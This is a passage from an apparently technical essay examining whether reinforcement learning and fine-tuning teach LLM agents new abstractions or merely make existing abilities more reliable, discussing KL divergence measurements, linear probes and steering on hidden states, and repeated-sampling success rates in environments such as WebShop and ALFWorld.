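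Huan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much training had changed the model's next-token predictions. On instruction-following tasks, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning without long reasoning. The larger change accompanied a drop in performance. The model scored 69.2 on these tasks before training, 70.0 after reinforcement learning and 41.4 after the fine-tuning.

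In one example, a user asks for a resignation email. RL changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response, whereas SFT with long reasoning changed 158, including several instances of "Wait". The SFT count is higher partly because that model writes more, so more tokens can differ.

The size of the shift in a model's hidden states does not show whether the model has learned an abstraction or memorised a pattern. Learning a useful new concept might change the hidden states only slightly, while learning a new writing style could change almost all of them. The models measured here answered single questions, so the measurements may not apply to agents that act over many steps.

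### What a probe can show

A probe can look for a specific piece of information. It is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state $h$ while the model itself stays unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe estimates

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes to test whether a model playing a game represents things it cannot see, such as an opponent's strategy or private cards. The model does not normally receive the probe's answers.

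A probe could test for an abstraction shared between environments by targeting a question that makes sense in all of them, such as whether the last command failed. Researchers would fit the probe to an agent's hidden states in WebShop, then apply it in ALFWorld without refitting. High accuracy in ALFWorld would suggest that the agent represents failure similarly when shopping and when doing chores. Fitting a separate probe in each environment could not show this, because each probe might pick up a different signal.

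Researchers also need to run the same test on the model before agent training. If its probe transfers equally well, the shared representation comes from ordinary language training and not from practice as an agent. A representation that appears only after agent training may still not affect the agent's decisions, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses. To check, researchers can push the hidden state along the direction $w$ and see whether the agent starts to act as if its command had failed.

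Parts of this programme already exist. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes on agents in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. It also steers agents by adding the typical difference between hidden states in successful and failed attempts. But no published study seems to have measured shared representations in agents trained on synthetic web experience. The claim that DreamGym's agents learn in an abstract representation space therefore has no direct support from the models' internal representations.

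### Reusing what the model could already do

If training only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, the untrained model should occasionally complete the tasks that the trained one completes reliably. Testing it once on each task can miss these successes. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task will do so at least once in 64 attempts with probability $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$. Che and colleagues' untrained model solved almost five times as many ALFWorld tasks when it had 64 attempts at each as when it had one.

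A model may be able to solve a task even if it fails all 64 attempts. Training on coin flips raised the number of tasks solved at least once, but the model could presumably have solved many of the extra tasks before training if it had issued fewer invalid commands. Trained models can also fail at tasks they are able to solve. With random sampling, AgentRefine completed 60% of ALFWorld tasks in an average attempt and 93% at least once in ten attempts, so further training could add about 30 points just by making it more consistent.

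The way RL works also gives this explanation some support, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. RL also failed to correct a model that kept applying the old rule after training on it for too long. But RL could still build something new in stages, because each round of attempts comes from an improved policy, which may reach and learn from situations that the original model never encountered.

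RL's tendency to preserve old skills does not show that a model has learned no new abstraction, since it could do both. Lin and colleagues summarise earlier work in which RL caused less forgetting than SFT, because a model that learns from its own attempts stays closer to its starting point. But even a small average change in output can change behaviour substantially. If a shopping agent searches again at the one step where it used to click "Buy", most of its text can stay the same while the result is completely different.

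The tendency isn't universal either, since Liu and colleagues' RL policies lost performance in most environments they had not trained in. Staying close to the starting model may also not be what makes an agent robust. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model, but it helped less with renamed commands than varied prompts did.

Matching the gains without any relevant training would be stronger evidence of reuse, for example with a better prompt, random rewards or steering along a direction already present in the untrained model. The best evidence against reuse would be tasks that the transferred policy completes reliably but the untrained model never completes, even with thousands of attempts and help with the command format. To test this for DreamGym, researchers could give the untrained model many attempts at the WebArena tasks that the WebShop policy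 solved. If it solved nearly all of them at least once, practice in the simulated shop probably made the agent more reliable without teaching it anything new about the web.
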